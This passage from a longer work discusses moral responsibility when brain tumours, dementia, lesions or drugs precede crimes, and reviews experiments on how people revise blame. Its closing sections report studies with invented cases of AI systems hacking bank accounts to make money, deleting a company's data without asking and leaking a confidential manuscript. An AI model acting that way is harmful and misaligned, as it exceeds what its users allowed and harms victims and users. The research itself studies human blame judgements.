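According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, which draws on the case report and interviews with both doctors, for most of his life the teacher had no abnormal sexual urges that he could remember. In 2000 he began collecting sex magazines and visiting pornographic websites, where he focused on images of children and adolescents. He then made subtle advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a twelve-step programme for sexual addiction because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

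The day before a judge was due to send him to prison, he walked into a hospital with a headache. He talked about suicide and about raping his landlady, and he propositioned the nurses. The Hook's *Pedophile fix* adds that by the next day he had trouble walking and had repeatedly urinated on himself. A scan showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eye that helps people restrain their impulses.

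Surgeons removed the tumour a few days later, and the urges faded. The judge let him complete a Sexaholics Anonymous programme, and he eventually went home to his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly grew back, and he went back to collecting pornography. After a second operation the urges faded again.

### Knowing that it was wrong

Swerdlow said that the teacher "knew what he was doing was wrong" but thought there was nothing wrong with him, and did not stop. According to the case report, he tried hard to hide his behaviour because he considered it unacceptable. He therefore cannot be excused on the ground that he did not know what he was doing or that it was wrong. His ignorance of the tumour matters only to what precautions we could expect of him. Since he thought he was healthy, he had no reason to ask for a brain scan, but he did have reason to keep away from his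 stepdaughter, because he knew what he wanted to do to her.

Unlike JoJo and Sally, the teacher seems to have had decent values and then acquired an urge that conflicted with them, so he is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else.

It is harder to say whether he showed ill will. He knowingly put his own pleasure before a child's safety. As with the treasurer, whether this is good evidence of ill will depends on how much control he had.

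The evidence about his control is mixed. He hid his behaviour from his wife, so he was still responding to some reasons. By the time he reached the hospital, he could not behave himself for a single day, even though he was about to be sentenced and had strong reason to make a good impression. Most offenders in his position could have done so. But he had made the advances to his stepdaughter well before then, while he was still hiding what he did, so the best evidence that he had lost control comes from after the crime. If the tumour was growing throughout, he may have a stronger excuse for propositioning the nurses than for what he did at home.

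A general exemption would be too broad for him, as it was for the treasurer, since his doctors found him charming and intelligent.

### What removing the tumour shows

Doctors have three reasons to think the tumour caused the teacher's behaviour: the urges began in middle age, ended when surgeons removed the tumour, and came back when it regrew. The first reason is weak by itself, because people change in middle age for many reasons. The second is stronger, but by the time of the operation he had been convicted, faced prison and had a family to win back, any of which might have made him reform or pretend to.

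The relapse helps to exclude these explanations. He had already been through the trial and a treatment programme when the tumour regrew, yet he still began collecting pornography again. If the whole sequence were a coincidence, his behaviour would have had to change in step with his tumour four times by chance. The evidence would be even stronger if someone who had not seen the scans had rated his behaviour, but it is hard to believe that the tumour made no difference.

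It is less clear how the tumour changed the man. Burns thought it might have released urges he already had. In most published cases of sexual interest in children after brain disease, nobody recorded the patient's earlier interests. Where somebody did, about one patient in five had already been attracted to children. If the man had felt this attraction for years without acting on it, the tumour could still excuse him even though the attraction was his own, because it took away the restraint he had shown.

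Even a perfect removal test would not show that the teacher was unable to resist, for the reason Morse gave about Cystkopf's cyst. If surgeons could cut out an embezzler's greed, he would stop stealing, but that would not show he had been incapable of honesty.

The test does allow a comparison of the man with himself. His upbringing and moral beliefs were the same before the tumour, while he had it and between the operations, and he seems to have behaved acceptably whenever it was absent. That is good evidence about his character, and it gives his wife a reason to trust him again as long as his scans are clear.

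### The paediatrician's trial

In an Italian case, the wrongdoer's moral understanding was also in doubt. Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician*, written by the defence experts and two colleagues, describes a respected doctor who had been married for over 40 years. Police arrested him after someone caught him behaving sexually towards a girl in a kindergarten surgery with the door wide open. His wife said he had been irritable for about two years. He had also stolen postcards from museum shops, cried or laughed for no reason and taken thousands of photographs a day. When he was arrested, he did not seem to realise he had done anything seriously wrong.

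These symptoms suggested damage to the frontal lobes, and his double vision and tunnel vision suggested pressure on the nerves behind the eyes. A scan showed a clivus chordoma, a rare, slow-growing tumour that starts in the bone at the base of the skull. The defence experts argued that it had altered his sexual desires by displacing the hypothalamus, and had weakened his inhibitions and moral reasoning by pressing on the orbitofrontal cortex. They believed neither change alone would have been enough to cause his behaviour. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges and the other symptoms disappeared, and he developed a strong sense of guilt.

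*On the Stand. Another Episode of Neuroscience and Law Discussion From Italy* (Farisco and Petrini, 2013) gives a less sympathetic picture of the doctor. He confessed to abusing six children under ten and had filmed three of the incidents. The opposing experts said the tumour pressed on the brainstem, not the frontal cortex. They accepted that it could alter his perception of risk, but denied that it could stop him from seeing that his acts were wrong. The judge rejected the tumour defence, sentenced him to five years in prison and banned him from public office for life.

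Both sides could explain some of the facts. The open door might mean that he saw nothing wrong with his actions, or only that he underestimated the chance of being caught. The opposing experts were right that poor judgement about risk is no excuse, since a burglar who forgets about the cameras is as guilty as one who remembers them. The filming looks like deliberate planning, but it might also have been part of his new obsession with photography. The defence had the stronger argument about anatomy, because the tumour had displaced the pituitary gland above it, which is hard to explain if the tumour was growing only downwards.

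Farisco and Petrini report two reasons for the verdict. One was that scientists had linked paedophilia to brain disease in very few cases, and the defence had cited only two. The defence experts later replied that the rarity of a condition tells us little about its effects on someone who has it. They were right. Suppose that one in 100 men with such a tumour begins to abuse children in his sixties, compared with one in 10,000 other men of that age. Ninety-nine per cent of the men with tumours would not begin to abuse children at that age, but among those who did, the tumour would be responsible for about 99 cases in every 100. Nobody knows the real figures, so the judge had grounds for caution.

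The judge's other reason was that the experts disagreed. Their disagreement is a poor reason to conclude that the doctor was fully responsible, though a court must decide somehow when the evidence is inconclusive. Italian law allows a complete or partial defence if a mental disorder removed or greatly reduced a defendant's ability to understand what he was doing or to control it. The judge accepted that the doctor had sexual, emotional and psychological problems, but did not see them as signs of mental impairment. Grandi (2022), in *Criminal Law and Neuroscience*, describes Italian courts in general as very cautious about such evidence and sometimes distrustful of it.

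If the defence experts were right, the doctor had a better excuse than the teacher, because the teacher knew that he ought to stop, whereas the doctor had lost some of his ability to see why he should. The guilt the doctor expressed after the operation supports their view, since it suggests that he could once again see what he had done. But he was also facing punishment, which gave him a reason to express guilt whether he felt it or not.

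### Dementia and the loss of concern

Frontotemporal dementia is a degenerative disease that often changes a person's character before it noticeably affects memory. In 2010 the neurologist Mario Mendez described four patients with the disease who had broken the law. They were fully conscious, understood what they were doing and knew the possible consequences, but did not care enough to be deterred.

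These patients are a problem for theories on which every excuse works by showing that the wrongdoer had no ill will. Their indifference to other people was real, and it explains what they did. They resemble the version of the treasurer whose medicine made her feel contempt for the shelter's residents, except that changing a prescription would not restore them. An attributionist could say that their victims were entitled to resent them.

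However, the indifference usually extends beyond the victim. One of the two elderly men described in an earlier paper by Mendez and colleagues, *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*, had frontotemporal dementia. He had tried to molest children, but he also hoarded things, overate, and intruded on other people's offices and conversations. Someone who has stopped caring about embarrassment, his health and his own interests is not showing particular contempt for his victim. He seems to have lost a general capacity for concern, so it is hard to see how we can demand that he show concern for others.

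Nobody can apply the removal test to these patients, because the disease cannot be cured. Doctors rely instead on brain scans, the way the symptoms progress and similarities between patients. It is also difficult to say when blame should end, because these patients lose responsibility gradually, as children gain it. A shoplifter in the first year of the disease may deserve some blame. By the fifth year his family will probably be managing him most of the time, and there will be little point in resenting him.

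### Charles Whitman

In August 1966 Charles Whitman killed his wife and mother, then took several guns to the top of a tower at the University of Texas and shot at the people below until police killed him. He had left a note asking for an autopsy to find out whether something was wrong with his brain, and the autopsy revealed a tumour. In *Forensic neuropathology*, Matschke (2026) notes that most experts thought it impossible to establish a link between the tumour and the killings.

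The case is famous because Whitman suspected a medical cause, but the evidence is much weaker than in the teacher's case. Whitman died that day, so nobody could remove the tumour and see whether he changed. The tumour was also not the only possible explanation, since he had grown up with a violent father. His note shows that his own thoughts alarmed him, but this is also true of many people who have no tumour.

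Even if the tumour caused his violent impulses, Whitman still chose his weapons, carried supplies up the tower and picked a position from which he was hard to hit. This planning is strong evidence against a sudden loss of self-control, but weaker evidence against other excuses, because a person with a delusion or a distorted sense of what matters may plan very well. To excuse him, we would need to know how the tumour affected his reasons for killing, which could not be learned from the autopsy. The note even counts against him to some extent, since a man who suspects he is becoming dangerous has a reason to hand over his guns.

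### Drugs that cause compulsive gambling

The best-known real drugs like the treasurer's medicine are the dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine. Doctors prescribe them mainly for Parkinson's disease. In a study published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and for binge eating. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one.

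If the drug explains the whole difference, about ten of every 17 affected patients would not have had the problem without it. This does not prove that the drug was responsible in any particular case, and the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people on and off the drug. A patient's own history can provide better evidence. Doctors can stop a drug more easily than they can remove a tumour. If the gambling starts soon after the first prescription and ends soon after the last, as the treasurer's did, the drug is the likely cause. A brain scan would not help much. One Parkinson's patient who began to use child pornography while taking such a drug had a normal scan.

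Didier Jambart, a Frenchman with Parkinson's disease, became a compulsive gambler while taking the dopamine agonist ropinirole, and he stole to pay for his gambling. His behaviour returned to normal after he stopped taking the drug. In 2012 an appeal court in Rennes ordered the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to pay him nearly €200,000. The ruling supports the claim that the drug caused his gambling, but the case was about compensation, so the court did not have to decide whether he was to blame for the thefts.

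Jambart's victims could accept that the drug made him gamble and still ask why it made him steal. Kelly's comparison with other patients would help to answer that question, but it can't be made from Weintraub and colleagues' figures, which show only how many patients had the urges.

### Can behaviour reveal a brain disorder?

Courts usually order a brain scan only if somebody suspects an illness, so some defendants may go to prison with undetected tumours. In *Profiling acquired pedophilia*, Camperio Ciani, Scarpazza and colleagues looked for signs that could identify such men. They distinguish acquired paedophilia, which appears after a brain disorder, from developmental paedophilia, which has no clear cause and usually begins early in life.

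The researchers reviewed 22 published cases of the acquired kind and found that the men had typically acted without planning, made no attempt to hide the offence and confessed as soon as the police arrested them. They also examined the court files of 66 men convicted in northern Italy, seven of whom had a confirmed neurological cause. A computer program sorted the 66 into two groups by how similar their cases were, and all seven fell into the smaller group. Six of the researchers' warning signs were more common in that group.

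| Warning sign | Larger group (41 men) | Smaller group (25 men, including all 7 with a diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 years old | 20% | 64% |
| No premeditation | 29% | 80% |
| No attempt to hide the offence | 17% | 84% |
| Spontaneous confession | 2% | 40% |
| Sense of guilt | 0% | 32% |
| No previous sexual offences | 51% | 100% |

These large differences are less impressive than they look because the program sorted the men by 17 features that included the warning signs, so the groups were bound to differ in some of them. The features also appear to have included the neurological diagnosis, which would have helped to put the seven men together. The other 59 had never had a neurological examination. Camperio Ciani and colleagues speculate that the remaining 18 men in the smaller group had undiagnosed brain disorders, but some of them may just have been older first offenders who were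 bad at concealment.

The teacher lacked two of the three signs that best distinguished the groups, because he was only 40 and he hid what he was doing. Yet the evidence that a tumour caused his behaviour is about as good as such evidence gets. The researchers say that the signs cannot establish a diagnosis and should only prompt a scan and a neurological examination. The list seems useful for that purpose, because an unnecessary scan does little harm compared with missing a tumour.

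Some of the signs may also matter directly to blame. If a man offends in front of witnesses and does not try to escape, this is some evidence that he could not control himself, whatever his scan shows. Careful planning likewise counts against an excuse based on lack of control, even if the scan shows a tumour, though the treasurer's case suggests that planning is not decisive.

### Lesions in a common network

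*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes 17 patients, found through a search of the medical literature, whose criminal behaviour had a clear connection in time with a brain lesion (an area of damage or abnormal tissue). Fifteen had no criminal record before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve had committed violent crimes. The lesions were in several parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in all the patients.

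The researchers then asked whether the damaged places were connected. They traced each lesion onto a standard map of the brain and used scans of healthy people at rest to look for regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at the lesion site. All 17 sites belonged to one network, which differed from the networks for lesions that cause four other disorders. The researchers found the same pattern in 23 further cases where it was uncertain whether the lesion had come before the crimes.

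The network overlaps with regions that are active when people make moral decisions, judge what things are worth and work out what others are thinking. It overlaps little with regions involved in cognitive control, the ability to hold back a response or keep to a goal. This might suggest that these patients had a problem with moral judgement rather than self-control. If so, their excuse would be closer to JoJo's than to the treasurer's.

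That inference is too quick, because each brain region contributes to many activities and the researchers did not test the patients' self-control. Later work also casts doubt on it. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, studied 61 lesions that had led to new aggression, 29 of them from patients in the earlier study of crime. They found two separate networks, both with disrupted connections to regions for emotional expression and cognitive control. Because one of the two groups included 25 patients with reported crimes, they suggested that self-control did play a part. *The origins of evil* re-examined Darby's 17 lesions using scans of antisocial people performing tasks, and found only weak overlap among the lesions' networks.

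Network studies may eventually help doctors predict which patients need watching. Michael Fox, one of Darby's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that nobody yet knew how well the method would predict criminal behaviour.

### What case reports leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from patients whom doctors found interesting enough to write about. Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist, made this criticism of Darby's study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*. Doctors tend to publish a case when they find a lesion in someone who has committed a crime. They rarely publish cases where the scan was normal, or where a patient with a large lesion kept behaving well. The published cases can therefore show that brain damage sometimes leads to crime, but not how often.

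Hindsight can also distort what relatives remember. Once they learn about a tumour, they may recall small oddities they would otherwise have forgotten, and forget earlier misconduct that doesn't fit that explanation. The paediatrician's theft of postcards could have been an early symptom, but many people without tumours also commit petty theft. Doctors can partly correct for this bias with evidence from before the diagnosis, such as work records and letters.

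The lesion may also be a result of the person's way of life. Graeme Fairchild, another of the experts, pointed out that people who commit crimes are more likely than others to injure their heads, because they get into fights and drive while drunk. This does not explain the teacher's tumour, but it may explain some of the many head injuries among prisoners. According to the neuropsychologist Huw Williams, studies usually find that people who have had a brain injury are about twice as likely to commit crimes afterwards as uninjured people. Part of that difference may have existed before the injury.

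Adolphs and colleagues (2018) state in *Searching for the neural causes of criminal behavior* that only a small fraction of patients with brain lesions commit crimes, wherever the lesion is. Frontotemporal dementia may be an exception, since Darby and colleagues cite research in which up to 57 per cent of patients had committed a crime.

Even if most patients with a similar tumour obey the law, a prosecutor cannot infer that the defendant could have obeyed it too, because most of them may never have felt the urge that he felt. As with the gamblers, the useful comparison is with patients who developed the same urge. Those who resisted it are hard to find, because a man who is attracted to children and never acts on it has strong reason not to tell his doctor.

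## Experiments on how people revise blame after learning the cause

The trustees have already blamed the treasurer when they learn about her medicine. Psychologists study such second judgements by describing a wrong act to people, asking how much they blame the wrongdoer, then telling them something new and asking again. The results help show whether people change their minds for the reasons that philosophers think excuse someone, or whether the change depends more on how angry they were at first.

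### Two theories of how people blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, argue that people normally blame on the basis of evidence. In their path model, a person who notices that an event has violated a norm first considers whether a person or group caused it, and then whether they did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, she considers the agent's reasons and blames him less if they justify what he did. If it was unintentional, she considers whether he should have prevented the event and whether he could have. If John presses a wall button and unintentionally starts Mary's treadmill, how much she blames him depends on whether he had a duty to check what the button did and whether he could have checked.

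Malle and colleagues also give a social reason to expect people to be careful when they assign blame. Blame can damage the person who receives it, so others expect a blamer to have grounds. Malle and colleagues call this expectation the demand for warrant. Someone can say that an act is just wrong without being able to explain why, but it would be odd to say that a man deserves blame and then admit to having no idea why. Because others can check the facts, a blamer has a motive to get them right.

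The treasurer's case does not fit easily into the model. She made the transfers intentionally, and her reasons did not justify them. In the model's basic form, a person's capacities matter only when the act was unintentional, so trustees who followed it strictly would blame her fully whatever the specialist said. To excuse her, they would have to decide that the drug, rather than she, caused the loss, or that she never really intended the transfers. Neither is true, though people may still reason this way when they hear about a physical cause.

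The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks people assign blame much less carefully. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000), he agrees that they consider how much control a wrongdoer had, including whether she chose the act freely, how much it contributed to the harm, and whether she wanted or foresaw the result. But people also have quick emotional reactions to the act, the harm and the kind of person involved, and these reactions distort their view of the evidence. An angry donor may exaggerate how much control the treasurer had, accept weaker evidence against her than he normally would, or search for facts that support the blame he already feels. Alicke calls this blame validation. He thinks people blame by default and often make too little allowance for mitigating circumstances.

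One of Alicke's earlier experiments, reported in *Culpable Causation* (1992), illustrates the idea. Participants read about a man who was speeding home and had an accident with several causes. In one version he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. People named him as the main cause more often in the cocaine version, though his motive did not affect how the cars collided.

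These participants' judgments are defensible if they assumed that a man with cocaine to hide was driving more recklessly than a man with a present. But if they only disliked him more, they made the mistake Alicke describes. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) put the view more strongly in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, where they describe blame as automatic and say that people revise the standards of evidence to support their first suspicion.

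### Judging the same act twice

The two theories predict different responses to the discovery of an excuse. If people blame first and look for support afterwards, they should change their judgement more when new information makes the wrongdoer look worse than when it makes her look better. They should also stay close to their original judgement. If people respond to evidence, they should change their minds about as readily in either direction, and by more when the new information is stronger.

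Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle tested these predictions in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019), which reports six experiments. Participants read about someone who had violated a norm and judged how much blame the person deserved. They then learned something new about what caused the event or what the person was thinking, and judged again. In the first four experiments, with students, internet users and members of the public, people adjusted their blame in proportion to the strength of the new information. Mitigating facts lowered blame about as much as aggravating facts raised it, and people's first judgement did not stop them from revising it. The same was true in a fifth experiment, in which participants also did a distracting mental task.

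Participants showed bias in the sixth experiment, where they judged members of a group other than their own. Monroe and Malle attribute this to a weaker demand for warrant, meaning that people are less likely to have to justify blaming an outsider and so take less care. If this is right, the trustees would probably treat the treasurer more fairly than they would treat a stranger from a group they disliked, even on the same medical evidence.

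These results count against the idea that people are generally unwilling to withdraw blame. They are weaker evidence about people who are angry and have suffered a loss. The participants had no stake in the story and had to accept the new information as true because it came from the experimenters. Alicke's theory is mainly about how people treat ambiguous evidence, and a plain statement of fact leaves little room for interpretation. The treasurer's donors would hear about the medicine from a woman who had a motive to find an excuse, and they could easily tell themselves that her specialist was being kind.

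In *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias"*, Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found that good news can have a larger effect than bad news. In one of their stories, the captain of a fishing boat decides not to buy expensive nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Some participants first read that he sold dolphin fins on the black market, and then that paying for the nets would have forced him to lay off much of his crew. Others read the same facts in the opposite order. In the first study, 122 adults read 24 such stories and rated either the act or the agent on a seven-point scale, before and after the final piece of information. In half of the stories, that information was morally irrelevant, to provide a comparison.

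People changed their ratings more when new information improved a bad impression than when it worsened a good one. Many earlier experiments had found the opposite, but their participants usually learned about a separate good or bad deed, such as giving money to charity, which did not change the meaning of the first. When Kim and colleagues tested unrelated information as well, ratings no longer changed more for the better than for the worse. The donors would probably react similarly. Hearing that the treasurer once rescued a drowning child would tell them little about the transfers, but hearing about her medicine gives them a reason to reconsider why she made them.

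This seems to be partly because people more often took the good news to show that something outside the captain had caused his decision. The more they saw the cause as external, the more favourable their judgement became. But his need to protect his crew's jobs is closer to a justification than an excuse, because it suggests that he may have made the right choice. People also rated how moral he or his action was, not how much he was to blame. The experiment therefore shows that people can readily improve their opinion of someone, but not whether they would treat a tumour or a craving as an external cause.

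### Physical causes and bad experiences

Some causes lower blame more than others, and not always for good reasons. In *Explaining Away Responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) gave students and suburban residents questionnaires that described undesirable behaviour and something that had led to it. The cause was either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or an experience, such as having abusive parents. Respondents tended to excuse people more when the cause was physiological. In those cases they were also more likely to describe the behaviour as "automatic", and less likely to mention willpower or character.

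The vignettes in *Explaining away responsibility* (2005) also varied how often people with the same condition behaved the same way, and whether the threat of bad consequences would deter the behaviour. Both facts are good evidence about how much control the wrongdoer had. If nearly everyone with a certain imbalance becomes violent, an ordinary amount of self-control is probably not enough to prevent it, and under Kelly's standard the wrongdoer would have a strong excuse. Yet these facts affected people's judgements less than whether the cause was physiological. Deterrence made a significant difference only when the cause was physiological.

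The participants gave more weight to the chemical imbalance than to more direct evidence of an incapacity. They may have treated the imbalance as a sign of an incapacity, but that would be sensible only if they had nothing better to go on. They seem to have made roughly the mistake that Moore and Morse warn against, of treating a cause as an excuse. An abusive childhood also affects a person by changing his brain, so the two kinds of cause differ partly in how someone describes them.

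This tendency may help the treasurer more than she deserves. A drug's effects seem like something that happens to a person, so the trustees may think of her transfers as reflexes, even though they required planning. If she had instead developed an urge to gamble after her husband's death, they might blame her more, even if the urge was just as hard to resist. The same tendency could work against Robert Harris, whose history consists mostly of what other people did to him.

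Learning about a wrongdoer's childhood can reduce blame. In *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has* (2017), Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce gave people "historicist narratives", accounts of how a wrongdoer came to be the kind of person he is. These narratives reduced blame by weakening people's belief that he was responsible for having become cruel, not by persuading them that he had been unable to choose differently when he acted.

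Ordinary people therefore seem to accept an excuse that theories based on control at the time of acting leave out. They may also be applying a standard that, as Galen Strawson argued, nobody meets. But a brutal childhood can limit someone's later chances to change, so people may be responding to a real difference of degree.

### Manipulated wrongdoers

Philosophers who discuss Plum and Sally usually rely on their own reactions, but psychologists have tested similar cases on other people. In *Manipulating Morality* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw described wrongdoers who acted under pressure from a situation that someone else had created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the other person had intended him to commit that very act, but only if what he did closely matched the plan. Phillips and Shaw trace the effect to people's beliefs about causation. People are more inclined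 to say that the other person caused the act when it is just what that person planned.

This conflicts with the view that a manipulator's malice adds nothing to his victim's excuse. If people reason about drugs in the same way, they will blame the treasurer less if an enemy put the medicine in her tea to make her steal than if a pharmacist gave it to her by mistake, even if the craving is equally strong. They may be wrong to do so, or they may be treating the manipulator's plan as evidence that the victim had little chance of escaping, since a manipulator who wants a particular result may keep adjusting the pressure until he gets it. To find out which explanation is right, we would need to tell participants how strong the pressure was and that nobody would have increased it.

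In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran experiments that separated several features of manipulation. They confirmed that people hold a manipulated person less responsible. The reduction was largest when the manipulator bypassed the person's own mental states, so that what she thought and wanted no longer made much difference to the outcome. This result fits bypassing views but does not prove them right. It also suggests that excusing Sally is not peculiar to people who study philosophy.

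### Judges and biological evidence

Evidence about a wrongdoer's biology may matter most at sentencing. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 American state trial judges to read a fictional case based on a real one. A man had committed aggravated battery, and an expert had diagnosed him as a psychopath. According to Stanford Law School's *How Genetic Explanations for Violent Behavior Influence Criminal Sentencing*, half the case files also included scientific evidence linking his psychopathy to a genetic cause.

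The judges who read this evidence gave him an average of 12.8 years in prison, about 8 per cent less than the 13.9 years the other judges gave. About 48 per cent of those who read it listed at least one mitigating factor, compared with about 30 per cent of those who did not. Greene and Cohen had expected neuroscience to undermine people's belief that criminals deserve to suffer. If the evidence had that effect on these judges, the effect was small.

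The title refers to a worry that biological evidence could both help and hurt a defendant. A judge may think that a man born without normal sympathy is less to blame for his cruelty but more likely to be cruel again. These thoughts are consistent, because the first is about what he deserves for past acts and the second is about what he might do in the future. But they can change his sentence in opposite directions, so a modest net change in its length could result from two large effects that partly cancel out.

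Psychopathy seems to have had this double effect even without the extra evidence. The judges, who came from 19 states, treated the diagnosis itself as a reason for a heavier sentence (Medical Xpress, 2012). They tended to see psychopathic criminals as dangerous whether or not they had read about the biology, according to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*. The scientific testimony may therefore have led the judges to blame the man less without adding much to the fear they already had.

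Johannes Fuss, Harald Dressing and Peer Briken repeated the experiment with German judges in 2015. The genetic evidence lowered the judges' estimates of the man's legal responsibility but did not change the average prison sentence. However, it raised the share of judges who ordered him into a secure psychiatric hospital from 6 per cent to 23 per cent. A person judged less responsible may therefore still be confined for longer.

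*Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019) describes an experiment in which 330 participants could send a defendant to prison, to hospital or to both. They chose less time in prison and more time in hospital when the defendant had a brain disorder than when he had a similar psychological disorder. A wish to protect the public did not explain the longer hospital stays well, though the researchers had expected it to. People seemed to be thinking more about what the defendant deserved and whether society owed him treatment.

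Other experiments have found no reduction in punishment. In two studies with 1,161 members of the public acting as jurors, a neurological explanation of a psychopath's behaviour did not lead to a lighter sentence, and adding pictures of his brain made no difference. The jurors also thought that a psychopath with a neurological explanation was less dangerous and more likely to benefit from treatment, which is the reverse of what the double effect predicts. People may fear a brain disorder less if they think doctors can treat it than if they think it is permanent, so experimenters need to tell participants which it is.

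An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected to reducing sentences on these grounds because drug and alcohol abuse also have a biological basis, as does antisocial personality disorder, which about half of prisoners have. If biology reduces a psychopath's sentence, it should also reduce the sentences of people with these conditions. Courts could avoid this result by asking what a defendant was unable to do, as Morse recommends. But in the American experiment, the defendant's biology might explain his lack of sympathy, which may be a real obstacle to acting well. The objection therefore does not show that the judges were wrong to give him a lighter sentence.

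Prison sentences are also a poor measure of blame. A judge who thought the man was half as blameworthy might still give him a long sentence to keep him away from other people. Asking about blame and danger separately is a better way to find out how much the judge excuses him.

### Blame for an AI system and its user

People also readily blame artificial intelligence systems, though whether such a system can deserve blame is a separate question. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an invented case in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the first version, a user tells the system to make money, and the system chooses to do it by hacking. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, the 50 participants gave the AI system an average of 78 and the user 45.

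The researchers then varied who chose what. In some versions they also swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| What happened | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek money and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |
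| The AI orders the hacking and the human does it | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

These ratings partly agree with the path model. Participants gave more blame to whoever chose the illegal method without being told to use it than to whoever only asked for money. In the first study, 26 per cent of participants' explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20 per cent mentioned autonomy and 18 per cent mentioned the violation of a norm. At least some participants, then, did not treat the AI system as just a faulty machine that caused a loss.

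But people judged an AI system that followed an order much less harshly than a human who followed the same order (47 versus 87). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think of an AI system as having less freedom to refuse. If so, participants accepted something like the plea "They left him no alternative" for the AI system but not for the human. Some may also have thought that blame applies less to machines whatever they do. The first would be an excuse and the second an exemption, but both would lower the ratings, so the ratings can't be used to tell which one participants applied.

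Earlier experiments had mixed results. In some studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the automated system more than a human driver. In another study, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. The setting evidently matters, so people may not react to every harmful AI system as they did to the bank hacker.

A further experiment added information about the company that developed the AI system. In one version, the company's tests before release had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the company never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. Learning about the developer lowered the blame they gave to the user but left their judgements of the AI system largely unchanged.

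In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI system as a language model that made a plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When the system had chosen the hacking itself, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70. Compared with participants who read about a single system, they thought the AI had less causal influence and less foresight, but the researchers do not report a similar fall in its blame. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing in both versions. A more detailed account of how a machine works can therefore change how much people blame its user, even if it gives no new facts about him.

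### Where blame goes when the AI system cannot bear it

American law does not let a jury assign legal fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the blame they would have given the system. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm. In one case, a generative AI system deletes a company's data without asking, and in another, a system reveals a confidential manuscript. In each of two cases, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that runs it). They then learned that the AI system could not bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

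Of the 190 participants who passed the researchers' checks, 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so more often in the two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm. Whether someone blamed the system correlated only weakly (0.12 and 0.11) with how far they thought everyday AI systems could plan, control themselves, or feel pleasure and pain.

Some arguments for making the deployer pay the AI system's share treat the system as an employee or a product. An employer is normally liable for what its employees do at work, and even a careful manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call it "blame leakage" when some of the AI system's share ends up with the victim or the user. Three participants who began with the same judgement of the leaked manuscript illustrate the possibilities.

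| Judgement | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's second judgement | 10% | 55% | 35% | not available |
| Second participant's second judgement | 12% | 47% | 41% | not available |
| Third participant's second judgement | 25% | 30% | 45% | not available |

The first participant moved the whole 15 per cent to the deployer, so there was no leakage. The second scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which raised the user's from 35 to about 41 per cent (35 divided by the remaining 85). The victim and the user together gained 8 points, which the researchers count as leakage only if the deployer ought to absorb everything. The third participant gave the victim and the user more than their proportional shares and the deployer less fault than before, which is leakage whether the deployer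 ought to absorb everything or the three ought to share it proportionally.

Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 of the judgements analysed. When they judged again with the AI system removed, they shifted some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user in 71 of these cases, or 73 per cent. By the stricter, proportional measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 per cent. The difference between the two results depends on a moral assumption about who should take over the fault, which the experiment cannot settle. Some of the changes may also be noise, because no comparison group judged again with the AI system still included.

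The experiment gives some support to both theories of blame. The researchers asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. They then used the path model to rank the parties by these answers. In the second round, participants gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. But when two parties had the same answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts who will get more blame much better than it predicts how much they will get.

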